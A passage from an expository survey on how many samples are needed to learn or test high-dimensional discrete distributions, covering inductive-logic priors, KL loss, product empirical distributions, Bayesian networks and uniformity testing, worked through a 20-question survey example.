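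Mary Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), proved a result of this kind for all of Carnap's λ-rules. If one individual has a property and a second resembles it in some respects but is known to differ in another, the probability that the second has the property stays at its initial value of 1/2. Hesse discussed Peter Achinstein's example of whether the metal rhodium has some property. Evidence that platinum has it should count for more than evidence that oxygen does, but under the λ-rules neither changes the probability.

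Hesse considered this a serious problem because no two real things are alike in every respect. Applying a λ-rule requires ignoring some known differences, which conflicts with Carnap's own requirement to use all available evidence. *Explication of Inductive Probability* (Maher, 2010) defends Carnap's approach more generally, arguing that most common criticisms are spurious and the rest are not fundamental. In the survey, however, the difficulty has large practical effects because almost every new respondent gives a set of answers that nobody has given before.

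Carnap's own remedy, published with Wolfgang Stegmüller in 1959, was to mix two rules. One is the symmetric rule over all combinations of properties. The other applies a λ-rule to each property separately and multiplies the results, as if the properties were independent. Hesse extended this mixture to three properties and showed that it makes similarity count. For example, suppose that platinum has the third property and that the first two properties are known for both metals. With λ = 2 and equal weight on the two rules, Hesse's formulas give these probabilities that rhodium has the third property:

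| Known properties on which the metals agree | Symmetric rule | Separate rules | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| one | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Similarity has no effect under the separate rules alone, because the other properties never affect the prediction. In the mixture, the probability rises with each property on which the metals agree.

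The mixture also lets a reasoner discover that properties are independent. As Huttegger explains, a Dirichlet prior gives independence a probability of zero, because the independent distributions form a surface with fewer dimensions than the set of all distributions. In the survey, the surface has 20 dimensions and the full set has 1,048,575. No finite amount of data can raise a probability of zero, so the reasoner must give independence some weight at the start. But Huttegger doubts that this is a principled account of analogy, since a prior can put weight on independence without making similar kinds support each other, and vice versa.

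Brian Skyrms proposed mixing several asymmetric Dirichlet priors. On a wheel of fortune, for example, each prior can favour a different region, so that a result also raises the probability of nearby results. As data accumulate, the influence of nearby results fades and the predictions approach the observed frequencies. This may take a very long time when K is large, so the initial choice of which outcomes to treat as similar can still affect the predictions with any sample one could realistically collect.

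Huttegger's own rule makes the influence permanent. It predicts an outcome for one type of individual by adding β times the counts for another type to that type's own counts. Suppose a treatment has three possible results, α = 1 for each, and β = 1/2. If all ten women treated so far recovered and no men have been treated, the probability that the first man recovers is (0 + 5 + 1)/(0 + 5 + 3) = 3/4. If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men recover in the long run, and equal numbers are treated, the prediction for men settles at about 47 percent instead of 40 percent. Huttegger defends this for cases in which the two types remain dependent on each other.

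Transferring evidence between similar sets of answers saves samples only if their probabilities are related. In the population with hidden signs they are not, so a reasoner who did this would learn nothing useful and could be misled.

### Kullback–Leibler loss

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured the information in a sample in the lower-bound proof, can also measure the error of an estimate P̂ of a distribution P:

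KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/P̂(x)).

Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of −ln P̂(x) when outcome x occurs. The divergence is the average amount by which this penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who knows P. The penalty is infinite when an outcome occurs whose estimated probability is zero, so the joint empirical distribution has infinite loss until every outcome in the support has appeared in the sample. Canonne notes that without strong assumptions about P, no finite number of samples can guarantee that this loss is finite. Adding a positive constant to every count keeps the loss finite.

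Adding 1 to every count is Laplace's rule, which corresponds to α = 1. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, gives a bound on its expected loss that holds for every distribution:

ln(1 + (K − 1)/(m + 1)).

For the survey with 10,000 respondents, this is 4.66. When m is much larger than K, it is close to K/m. As m grows with K fixed, the best possible worst-case expected loss is about half as large, (K − 1)/(2m). Van der Hoeven and colleagues credit Braess and Sauer with a variant of the add-constant estimate that reaches this rate by adjusting the constants to the data.

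An expected loss of 0.02 keeps the average total variation distance below 0.1, by Pinsker's inequality. Setting (K − 1)/(2m) equal to 0.02 gives about 26 million respondents, the same order of magnitude as the number needed for total variation. The formula doesn't apply when m is smaller than K. For 10,000 respondents it gives a loss of 52, but the uniform distribution never has a loss above ln K, or 13.9.

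For samples much smaller than K, Paninski recommends α = −c·ln c, where c = m/K. This is asymptotically the best choice for the worst case as c approaches zero. With 10,000 respondents it gives α ≈ 0.044. The expected losses in two of the populations described earlier are approximately:

| α | All sets equally common | 1,000 equally common sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 4.6 |
| 0.044 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
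| 1/K | 9.1 | 0.06 |

Paninski's choice is never the best of the three here, but it avoids the very large losses. If 10,000 respondents gave 10,000 different sets, it would assign about 82 percent of the probability to the sets nobody gave. Paninski also proves that no estimator can bring the worst-case expected loss to zero while m/K stays bounded.

The best α also depends on the measure of error. For squared error, *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives α = √m/K for the minimax estimate, which leaves about 1 percent of the probability on the unobserved sets in the same example. This α depends on the sample size, so it is hard to interpret as a belief about the population. It lowers the worst-case squared error by only about 2 percent compared with the joint empirical distribution, and statisticians almost never use it.

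#### A guarantee with high probability

Mourtada also determined the best guarantee on the loss that holds with probability 1 − δ. For m at least K and δ not extremely small, it is of the order of

(K + ln K·ln(1/δ))/m.

The corresponding theorem for total variation has no factor ln K in front of ln(1/δ). The extra factor comes from outcomes that the sample misses. Suppose that almost everybody gives the same set of answers, but a share ln(1/δ)/m of the population gives one other set. With probability about δ, nobody in the sample belongs to this minority. The forecaster then has no evidence about which of the K − 1 other sets a minority might give, and has to divide a small probability among all of them, so the minority's actual set receives far too little probability.

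Mourtada reaches this rate by setting α to 1 or ln(1/δ)/K, whichever is larger. In the survey, α stays at 1 unless δ is below exp(−1,048,576), so Laplace's rule is optimal up to a constant for any realistic δ. But the constant in Mourtada's upper bound is 110,000, so the theorem shows how the loss depends on K and δ but is too loose to determine how many respondents to recruit.

Mourtada also shows that a lucky sample is very unlikely to let an estimator beat the bound. For m at least K, every estimator has some distribution on which its loss is at least K/(4600m) with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−K/3000). For the survey, the chance of a smaller loss on that distribution is below 10^−150. The proof is again Bayesian. Mourtada draws the distribution's support at random and shows that every estimator's probability of a large loss, averaged over these draws, is close to 1.

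### How quickly posteriors converge

For finite K, enough data will override the prior. The prior's weight in the Dirichlet formula is αK/(m + αK), which goes to zero as m grows, so the predictive probabilities converge to the observed frequencies for every positive α. In inductive logic, this property is called Reichenbach's axiom.

With α = 1, the data have less weight than the prior until m reaches K. If every respondent gives the same 20 answers, a reasoner with α = 1 needs 1,048,574 respondents before giving those answers a probability of 1/2. With α = 1/K, one respondent is enough, and ten raise the probability to 91 percent.

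But a small α removes only the delay caused by the prior. The reasoner's estimate then nearly matches the joint empirical distribution, which converges slowly when many outcomes are common. If all sets of answers are equally common, the reasoner with α = 1/K still has an error of about 0.37 after 1,048,576 respondents, because about 37 percent of the sets have not yet come up. It takes about 100 million respondents, or roughly 100 times K, to guarantee that the two reasoners' estimates are within 0.01 of each other.

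## Independent variables, estimated jointly or one at a time

For product distributions, the k^n/ε² bound holds for the joint empirical distribution, which does not use independence. The product empirical distribution needs only about nk/ε² samples, so the bound does not hold "even for product distributions", as people who cite it often add, when this estimator is used.

### The joint empirical distribution on fair coins

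Suppose the 20 answers are independent fair coin flips, so that each of the K possible sets of answers has probability 1/K. A sample of m respondents contains at most m different sets. The joint empirical distribution assigns probability zero to all the others, whose true probabilities add up to at least 1 − m/K. Its total variation error is therefore at least 1 − m/K for every possible sample. With 10,000 respondents, the error is at least 0.99.

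Lin first gives a similar argument, which shows only that m must be of order K, because the bound drops to zero once m reaches K. Lin's main theorem adds the factor 1/ε². For the uniform distribution, if m is below c·k^n/ε², where c is a constant just under 0.017, the error exceeds ε with probability at least 1 − O(1/k^n).

The proof starts with X_j, the number of respondents who give the j-th set of answers. The error is the sum of |X_j − m/K| over all K sets, divided by 2m. The counts are hard to analyse together because they must add up to m, so Lin replaces them with independent Poisson variables with the same mean, λ = m/K. By a standard result about throwing balls into bins, the true probability of a small error is at most four times the probability calculated with the Poisson variables.

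For λ of at least 2, a Poisson variable is on average at least 0.52·√λ away from its mean, and its variance is λ. The sum of K such distances therefore has a mean of at least 0.52·√(mK) and a variance of at most m. An error below ε requires this sum to be less than 2mε. When m is 0.017·K/ε², that is only about half of the mean. In the survey, the sum would have to fall about 266 standard deviations below its mean. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of t standard deviations to 1/t², so even after multiplying by four, the chance is below one in 17,000. For ε = 0.05, the theorem covers samples of up to about 7 million respondents. (When λ is below 2, the argument from unseen outcomes is enough.)

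Lin's constant is roughly ten times too small. For large m, the average error on the uniform distribution is close to the worst case over all distributions, so independent fair coins are about as hard to estimate with the joint empirical distribution as any dependent variables. An average error of 0.1 again takes about 17 million respondents. The joint empirical distribution treats each set of answers as a separate category, so a respondent who answers yes to question 7 provides no information about other sets that include that answer.

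### Populations with a likelier answer

Fair coins spread the probability as evenly as possible, and the joint empirical distribution does better when some answers are much more common than others. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, measure the spread of a distribution P by its half-norm,

(Σ √P(x))²,

where the sum runs over all joint outcomes. The half-norm is K for the uniform distribution and 1 if a single outcome has all the probability. It can take the place of K in the upper bound for arbitrary distributions, so the average error is at most half the square root of half-norm/m.

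For independent variables, the half-norm of the joint distribution is the product of the half-norms of the marginals, because the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. A yes/no question whose likelier answer has probability p contributes a factor of (√p + √(1 − p))², or 1 + 2√(p(1 − p)). If every question has the same p, the half-norms are:

| Probability of the likelier answer | Factor per question | 20 questions | 100 questions |
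|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | about 12,000 | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| 0.99 | about 1.2 | about 38 | 7.6 × 10^7 |

Predictable answers make the half-norm much smaller, but it still grows exponentially with the number of questions unless the answers become more predictable as questions are added.

For 20 questions with p = 0.9, the bound guarantees an average error of 0.1 with about 300,000 respondents. A direct calculation puts the number needed at just under 90,000. The bound is too high because the half-norm gives a lot of weight to sets of answers so rare that their total probability is negligible. Cohen and colleagues therefore leave out the rarest outcomes before computing the half-norm in their theorem on sample sizes.

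Their other bounds use the half-norm of the joint empirical distribution, so an analyst can compute them without knowing the true distribution. If all 10,000 respondents give different sets of answers, this half-norm is 10,000. The upper bound on the error is then above 1 and therefore uninformative, but the lower bound implies with 95 percent confidence that the error is more than 0.11. The analyst can therefore tell from the data that the estimate is poor, although if the answers were fair coin flips, the actual error would be 0.99, far above the lower bound.

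Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method beats the joint empirical distribution by more than a constant factor on the class of all distributions with a limited half-norm. That class includes distributions of dependent variables, so their result does not rule out a better method for independent variables.

### The product empirical distribution

Guo and colleagues prove that, for independent variables with at most k values each, the product empirical distribution is within ε of the truth in total variation, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least a constant times

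(nk/ε²)·log(1/δ).

Their proof measures the error of each marginal by its squared Hellinger distance,

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)·Q(x)).

For two product distributions, the last sum is the product of the corresponding sums for the marginals. If H_i is the Hellinger distance between the i-th marginals, then

1 − H² = (1 − H₁²)·(1 − H₂²)·…·(1 − H_n²).

The right-hand side is at least 1 minus the sum of the H_i², so the squared Hellinger distance between the joint distributions is at most the sum of the squared distances between the marginals.

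To bound the error of a single marginal, let p be the true probability of one of its values and p̂ the observed frequency. Since √p̂ − √p equals (p̂ − p)/(√p̂ + √p), its square is at most (p̂ − p)²/p. The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/m, so each value contributes at most (1 − p)/m on average. Summing over the k values and halving shows that the marginal's squared Hellinger distance is at most (k − 1)/(2m) on average. For the n marginals together, the bound is n(k − 1)/(2m).

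Total variation distance is at most √2 times Hellinger distance, so

E[TV] ≤ √(n(k − 1)/m).

In the survey, 2,000 respondents are enough to bring this bound down to 0.1.

#### From the average to high probability

Guo and colleagues need two further ideas for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. The bound (p̂ − p)²/p can be very large when an unlikely value turns up. If an answer has probability one in a million and one of 2,000 respondents gives it, the bound is about 0.25, although (√p̂ − √p)² is below 0.0005. They therefore replace p in the denominator with log(1/δ)/m whenever p is smaller than that, and account separately for the small error this causes.

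McDiarmid's inequality, which worked for the joint empirical distribution, is too weak here. Replacing one respondent can change all n marginals and move the product estimate by as much as n/m, so the inequality would require on the order of n²·log(1/δ)/ε² samples. Guo and colleagues instead represent each respondent by a vector with one entry for every value of every variable. The length of the sum of these vectors measures the error of all the marginals together. They use a concentration inequality for sums of random vectors to show that this length is rarely much above its average.

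#### Adding total variation distances

Adding the squared Hellinger distances of the marginals gives a total error of order √(nk/m). A simpler proof would add their total variation distances instead, which is valid because the total variation distance between two product distributions is at most the sum of the distances between their marginals. Each marginal's error is of order √(k/m), so the n errors add up to order n√(k/m), and this proof would require n²k/ε² samples, a factor of n more than the Hellinger proof.

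Kontorovich's *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) shows that the distances between the marginals of two product distributions do not determine the distance between the products, even approximately. Up to constants, the distance between the products is at least the square root of the sum of the squared marginal distances and at most the sum of the marginal distances. These bounds can differ by a factor of √n, and the paper proves that no bounds based only on the marginal distances can be closer.

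The proof compares two pairs of product distributions, illustrated here with 20 yes-or-no questions. In the first pair, the probability of a yes on each question is 0.05 in one population and 0 in the other. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475. The marginal distance on each question is 0.05 in both pairs, but the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.64 in the first pair and only about 0.18 in the second.

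Hellinger distance reflects this difference. The squared distance per question is about 0.025 for the rare answers and 0.00125 for the nearly fair coins. As Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart, with a fixed chance of success, is of order 1/H². For one question, that is about 40 respondents when a yes has probability 0.05 or 0, and about 800 when it has probability 0.525 or 0.475. An error of 0.05 in the frequency of a rare answer adds up faster across questions than the same error on a nearly fair coin, but it also takes far fewer samples to make it unlikely.

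Avital and colleagues also found a formula for the total variation distance between any two product distributions, up to a constant factor. For each variable, one draws a value from an equal mixture of the two marginals and divides the difference between its probabilities under the two marginals by their sum. The formula gives the average square root of the sum of the squared ratios, or 1 if that is smaller. With nearly fair coins, each ratio is ±1/n, and the formula gives 1/√n. In the example with rare answers, a yes is possible in only one population, so its ratio is 1 and the formula gives a constant.

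### The lower bound for independent variables

Guo and colleagues show that nk/ε² samples are also necessary, up to a constant factor. Their construction again uses hidden signs, this time attached to the values of each variable instead of to the joint outcomes. Each variable has one common value with probability 1 − 1/n and r pairs of rare values, so k = 2r + 1. In each pair, a hidden sign determines which value has probability (1 + ε)/(2nr) and which has probability (1 − ε)/(2nr).

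This gives nr hidden signs. A strategy consists of a guess for every sign. It earns 1 if exactly one variable takes a rare value and that value was guessed to be the likelier of its pair, and 0 otherwise. Each wrong guess lowers the expected utility by at least ε/(e·nr), where e is about 2.72, so a strategy with a constant fraction of wrong guesses loses on the order of ε. A sample falls into a given pair with probability 1/(nr), and finding the pair's sign takes about 1/ε² such samples, so the learner needs on the order of nr/ε² samples. Since r is proportional to k, this matches the upper bound apart from the factor log(1/δ).

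The construction requires at least three values per variable. For yes/no variables, the known requirement is of order n/ε² samples, and the hard case is n coins whose probabilities of heads differ from 1/2 by about ε/√n. Finding which way a single coin is biased takes about n/ε² samples, but each sample includes a toss of all n coins, so the same samples can be used for every coin.

In the survey with ε = 0.1, nk/ε² is 4,000, while k^n/ε² is about 10^8. For fair coins, a more exact comparison is possible. The average error of the product empirical distribution is approximately √(n/(2πm)) for large m, the same formula as for the joint empirical distribution but with n parameters instead of K − 1. An average error of 0.1 then takes about this many respondents:

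| Questions | Joint empirical | Product empirical |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 160 |
| 20 | 17 million | 320 |
| 30 | 17 billion | 480 |

Adding total variation distances would have suggested about 6,400 respondents for 20 questions, 20 times too many.

Lin concludes that a product distribution is easier to learn only if the method uses the independence. The variables must also actually be independent, and checking that takes samples too.

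### Choosing a strategy from independent data

Lin's theorem concerns total variation, and therefore the worst possible function of the answers, so it does not imply that empirical risk minimization fails whenever the data are independent. For the fixed list of 1,000 strategies considered earlier, 2,120 respondents are enough to estimate all the averages to within 0.05, whether or not the answers are independent, while nk/ε² is 16,000 for the same ε. The product estimate is also unnecessary for a set of strategies with a small pseudo-dimension.

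Empirical risk minimization fails when the set of strategies is rich enough to fit the sample. Suppose the 20 answers are fair coin flips, and a decision-maker can either take a safe payment of 0.5 or list a quarter of all possible sets of answers and receive 1 if the next respondent gives one of them. Every such list has an expected payoff of 0.25. After 10,000 respondents, some lists contain every set of answers observed, so their average payoff on the sample is 1 and empirical risk minimization chooses one of them. Even after 1,048,576 respondents, the list of the most frequent sets has an average payoff of about 0.60. The safe payment looks better than every list only after nearly two million respondents.

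The alternative, which Guo and colleagues call PERM, is to choose the strategy with the highest expected utility under the product empirical distribution. After 10,000 respondents, the error of that estimate is about 0.018, so no list appears to be worth more than about 0.27, and the decision-maker takes the safe payment. The guarantee for PERM holds for every set of strategies with utilities between 0 and 1, and the bound does not depend on the set's complexity.

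PERM can be harder to compute because the product empirical distribution may give positive probability to all K joint outcomes, while the joint empirical distribution does so for at most m. Guo and colleagues leave open whether finding the best strategy in classification problems is easier or harder under the product estimate, which can cover more outcomes but also has more structure.

### Linear VC dimension

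The bound nk/ε² is no help when a variable, such as a length or a price, has infinitely many values. In *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026) study which families of events still let one estimate all their probabilities at once. For arbitrary distributions, the answer depends on the family's VC dimension, the counterpart of pseudo-dimension for events. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of outcomes that the family shatters. A family of events shatters a set if, for every subset, some event contains that subset and none of the set's other outcomes.

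Holzman and colleagues call a set of outcomes colinear if the outcomes differ in only one variable, and so lie on a line parallel to one of the axes. The *linear VC dimension* is the size of the largest colinear set that the family shatters. With a fixed, finite number of variables, uniform estimation is possible for all product distributions (those with independent variables) if and only if the linear VC dimension is finite. Holzman and colleagues credit earlier work with results that imply this, and extend it to some families of distributions whose variables are weakly dependent.

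The VC dimension and the linear VC dimension can be very different. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because for any number of points on a circle, a convex polygon can include any chosen points and exclude the rest. But a convex set meets a line in an interval, so if it contains the outer two of three points on the line, it also contains the middle one. Convex sets can therefore shatter two points on a line but not three, and their linear VC dimension is 2.

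#### Why the plain average fails

The usual estimate of an event's probability is its observed frequency. Holzman and colleagues show that this estimate can be badly wrong even when the linear VC dimension is 1. Suppose two independent variables are each uniform over a million values. A *permutation graph* is an event that pairs each value of the first variable with exactly one value of the second, and vice versa. Each permutation graph has probability one in a million.

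With 100 samples, there is about a 99 percent chance that no two share a value of either variable. In that case, some permutation graph contains all 100 samples, so its observed frequency is 1, a million times its true probability. The variables are independent and uniform, so the failure comes entirely from the large number of permutations.

The product empirical distribution avoids this problem because it gives probability 1/10,000 to each of the 10,000 combinations of observed values. A permutation graph contains at most 100 of these combinations, one per row, so its estimated probability is at most 0.01.

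Holzman and colleagues use a somewhat different estimator, because their theorem also has to cover dependent variables. The estimator splits the sample in two and forms a grid of all combinations of the values observed for each variable in the first part. With enough samples, any two events that contain the same grid points are likely to have nearly the same probability. The estimator therefore groups events by the grid points they contain and chooses one representative from each group. It then measures how often each representative occurs in the second part of the sample, and uses that frequency as the estimate for every event in the group.

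The estimator chooses each group's representative before using the second part of the sample, so an event can't get a high estimate just because it fits those observations. A permutation graph may still contain all of them, but its estimate is the frequency of its representative. The number of groups is finite, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to the representatives as they would to a fixed list of strategies.

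#### Dependence on the number of variables

For product distributions and a family with linear VC dimension g, on the order of

n²·(g + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples are enough. Apart from constants and the δ term, the two-variable example with a million values needs 400 samples for ε = 0.1 by this formula, while nk/ε² is 200 million. In the survey the order is reversed. A line there contains only two sets of answers, so even the family of all events has a linear VC dimension of 2, and the formula gives 80,000 compared with 4,000.

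The general lower bound of Holzman and colleagues, (g + log(1/δ))/ε², does not depend on n. For some families, such as those whose events all lie on one line, the number of samples needed does not depend on n either. But for the family of all events on n yes/no variables, they prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to n, even though g stays at 2. It is an open question which property of a family determines whether the number of variables matters.

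With infinitely many yes/no variables, g is at most 2 for every family, so it no longer indicates whether estimation is possible. Estimating all events is impossible in this setting, but some families with infinite VC dimension need only one sample. One such family is built from events of the form "the long-run share of yes answers equals a". Under independence, each of these events has probability 0 or 1, and one sample, which is an infinite sequence of answers, is almost surely enough to determine which probability each event has.

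### Starting from an earlier estimate

An analyst often has advice about a distribution from an older survey or a model of a similar population. In *Product distribution learning with imperfect advice*, Bhattacharyya, John and colleagues (2025) ask whether such advice can reduce the n/ε² samples normally needed to learn n independent yes/no variables. The learner receives a suggested probability for each variable but doesn't know how accurate the suggestions are. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measure the quality of the advice by Λ, the sum of the absolute errors of all n suggestions.

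The learner needs samples even when the advice is perfect, because it has to check the advice. Testing whether independent variables have a given set of probabilities takes on the order of √n/ε² samples. The method of Bhattacharyya and colleagues begins with a test of this kind. It divides the variables into blocks, tests how far the advice is from the truth in each block, and combines the results into an upper bound on Λ. If this bound is below ε√n, the method considers only probabilities whose total distance from the advice is within the bound, and chooses those that best fit the samples. Otherwise it ignores the advice and uses the observed frequencies. Bad advice therefore increases the number of samples needed by little more than the number used for the test.

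Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

(n/ε²)·(n^(−η) + min(1, Λ²/(n^(1−4η)·ε²))),

where η is a setting between 0 and 1/4. A larger η can save more samples but requires better advice. For example, take 10,000 variables, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1. Perfect advice reduces the expression from 1,000,000 to about 400,000. If the errors add up to 1, an average of only 0.0001 per variable, it is about 800,000. The omitted logarithmic factors could cancel savings of this size, so the result matters mainly for very large n.

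The advice has to be this accurate because n/ε² samples already give good estimates. With that many samples, the observed frequency of heads for a fair coin is typically off by ε/(2√n). Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that if Λ is at least ε√n, an average error of ε/√n per variable, the advice cannot reduce the order of the sample size. Because Λ is the sum of the errors across variables, they need not be spread evenly, so an old survey that is nearly exact on most questions and clearly out of date on a few can still be useful.

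The savings also require every probability to stay away from 0 and 1. Suppose the advice gives each yes a probability of ε/n, while for an unknown subset of the questions the true probability is 2ε/n. The errors then add up to at most ε, but learning the distribution still takes on the order of n/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. A yes to any particular question comes up only about once in n/ε respondents, so a much smaller sample contains almost no evidence about whether that question belongs to the subset.

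## Variables with limited dependence, and the cost of testing for it

Many real variables depend on each other, but only in limited ways. Whether someone drives to work depends on whether they own a car, which depends in part on whether they live in a city. Among car owners, living in a city might make no further difference to whether they drive to work.

A *Bayesian network* describes dependence of this kind. It orders the variables and links each one to some of the earlier ones, called its *parents*. Given its parents' values, a variable does not depend on any other earlier variable. The probability of a joint outcome is therefore the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values. For a city dweller who has no car and does not drive to work, the factors are the probability of living in a city, the probability that a city dweller has no car, and the probability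 that someone without a car does not drive to work. Five numbers are enough to give the probabilities of all eight combinations of the three answers, while an arbitrary distribution needs seven.

Let d be the largest number of parents that any variable has. A yes/no variable with d parents needs 2^d probabilities, one for each combination of its parents' answers, so the whole network has at most n·2^d parameters. The exact maximum is (n − d + 1)·2^d − 1, because the first few variables in the order have fewer than d predecessors. The network is a product distribution when d = 0 and can represent every distribution when d = n − 1, where the formula gives 2^n − 1.

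### Learning a network with known links

To learn n yes/no variables in such a network, Canonne, Kane and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Bayesian Networks*, show that on the order of

2^d·n/ε²

samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, as long as d is at most n/2. If the analyst knows the links, the method is simple. For each question and each combination of its parents' answers, take the respondents who gave that combination and use their observed frequency of yes.

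Estimates for rare combinations are less accurate, but they also count for less in the total error. If a share π of the population gives a certain combination, about πm respondents contribute to its estimate, so the squared error is of order 1/(πm). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true network and the estimated one weights this error by π, so each combination adds about 1/m, regardless of π. With at most n·2^d parameters, the divergence is at most about n·2^d/m, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation error is at most of order √(n·2^d/m). The logarithmic factors come from combinations so rare that their estimates need separate treatment.

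For variables with k values, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, give a method that needs about k^(d+1)·n/ε² samples, again up to logarithmic factors. In the 20-question survey with ε = 0.1, the formula for yes/no variables gives:

| Most parents per question (d) | Parameters, at most | Respondents, 2^d·n/ε² |
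|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 39 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 143 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 11,263 | 2 million |
| no limit | 1,048,575 | 105 million (K/ε²) |

The first row is half the 4,000 that nk/ε² gives for independent variables, because the table's formula counts one parameter per question instead of two values. Both formulas omit constant factors.

### Why fewer samples are not enough

The lower bound uses a network in which the first d variables are independent fair coins. Their values select one of 2^d product distributions for the remaining n − d variables. With d = 3, the answers to the first three questions divide the respondents into eight equal groups. Within a group the other 17 answers are independent, but each group has its own 17 probabilities, chosen without regard to the other groups.

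A respondent in one group therefore provides no information about the other groups. The total variation error of the whole estimate is the average of the groups' errors, so a method with a small overall error must estimate most of the product distributions well. Estimating each one takes on the order of (n − d)/ε² respondents from its group, so the total for all 2^d groups is on the order of 2^d·(n − d)/ε². For d up to n/2, this matches the upper bound apart from logarithmic factors.

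If d is 19, each combination of the first 19 answers selects a single coin. The resulting distributions are the family of paired outcomes with hidden signs that gave the lower bound for arbitrary distributions.

### Learning the links as well

An analyst who does not know the links can fit every possible network to the same sample, then run a tournament that compares the fitted distributions two at a time and selects one that is nearly as accurate as the best. As with a fixed list of strategies, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With d = 3, each question has 1,160 possible sets of parents among the other 19, so there are fewer than 10^62 networks. The logarithm of that bound is about 141. Divided by ε², this gives about 14,000 respondents in addition to the 16,000 in the table, before constant factors.

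The computation is much harder, because nobody can fit 10^61 networks. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning from this few samples takes time exponential in n, and that there is plenty of evidence that the general problem is computationally hard. *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* (2024) proves that finding a network with a limited number of parameters is hard even when one is guaranteed to exist.

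The Chow–Liu algorithm is a fast method for d = 1. It measures the dependence between each pair of variables (190 pairs in the survey) and links the variables into the tree with the largest total dependence.

### Even parity

All these figures assume that the analyst knows a limit on d. Samples can show that the assumed limit is wrong, but some kinds of dependence are easy to miss.

Suppose that 19 of the answers are independent fair coin flips and the 20th always makes the total number of yeses even. Any 19 of the 20 answers are then exactly independent, because every combination of them is equally likely and determines the remaining answer. An analyst who checks every group of 2 to 19 questions will therefore find no dependence. However, the number of yeses is even with probability 1 in this population and 1/2 under the uniform distribution, and the total variation distance between the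 two is 1/2. The product empirical distribution approaches the uniform distribution as the sample grows, so its error stays near 1/2. A Bayesian network for this population needs a question with 19 parents.

An analyst who suspects a parity rule can find it with 40 respondents by searching all 1,048,575 groups of questions for one in which the number of yeses is always even or always odd. If the answers were independent fair coin flips, the chance of finding such a group by accident would be below one in 500,000. So few samples are enough because there are only about two million candidate rules. Hidden signs are harder because there are 2^524,288 possible patterns.

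### Counting repeated answers

A test for arbitrary dependence cannot rely on a list of suspected rules. The simplest version of the problem is *uniformity testing*, where the analyst must distinguish the uniform distribution from every distribution at least ε away from it in total variation. The standard test, proposed by Goldreich and Ron in 2000, counts the pairs of respondents who give identical sets of answers.

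Two respondents match with probability Σ P(x)², which is 1/K for the uniform distribution and higher for every other distribution. If P is at least ε from uniform, this probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/K by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A sample of m respondents contains about m²/2 pairs, so under the uniform distribution the number of matches averages m²/(2K), with a standard deviation of about m/√(2K). If P is at least ε from uniform, the expected number of matches is higher by at least 4ε² times this average. This increase exceeds the standard deviation once m is of order √K/ε².

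In the survey with ε = 0.1, √K/ε² is 102,400. With that many respondents, fair coins produce 5,000 matching pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 71. The paired distributions with γ = 0.2, which are at distance 0.1 from uniform, produce an average of 5,200. An analyst who rejects uniformity above 5,100 matches is wrong about 8 percent of the time, whether the distribution is uniform or paired. With 120,000 respondents and a cutoff again halfway between the two averages, the error rate falls to about 5 percent. The parity rule is easier to detect because it halves the number of possible sets, which doubles the average number of matches, from 8 to 16 with 4,096 respondents.

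*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that counting matches needs the fewest samples possible, up to a constant factor. The constant in the proof is so large that the guarantee requires about 82 million respondents for the survey, more than the 17 million that are enough to learn the whole distribution. The guarantee therefore has little practical use here, although the test itself works well.

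#### Why √K/ε² samples are necessary

With few samples, there are usually no matches to count. Under the uniform distribution, the chance of any match among m respondents is at most m²/K (*Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking*, 2025). For 512 respondents, this bound is 1/4.

A set of answers that appears only once provides no evidence about whether there are hidden signs. If coin flips determine the signs, the set's probability is equally likely to be (1 + γ)/K or (1 − γ)/K, which averages to 1/K, the same as under the uniform distribution. A difference appears only when a set occurs at least twice. The probability that two given respondents both choose that set is (1 + γ²)/K² on average, compared with 1/K² under the uniform distribution. Canonne (2026), in *A short note on (distribution) testing lower bounds via polynomials*, turns this into a short proof that the evidence from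 all K sets together, with m respondents, is of order m²γ⁴/K, which stays negligible until m reaches the order of √K/γ².

Testing takes fewer samples than learning because it doesn't require finding the sign of any individual pair. Each match reveals very little about the sign of its own pair, but thousands of matches together give enough evidence to decide reliably whether the distribution is uniform.

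The saving in samples nearly disappears if the test has to accept small deviations from uniform. No real population answers exactly like fair coins, so an analyst would usually rather know whether the distribution is close to uniform. Canonne shows that distinguishing distributions within 0.1 of uniform from those at least 0.7 away takes on the order of K/log K samples. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 76,000 respondents in the survey, compared with about 2,000 to distinguish an exactly uniform distribution from one at least 0.7 away.

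### Testing independence

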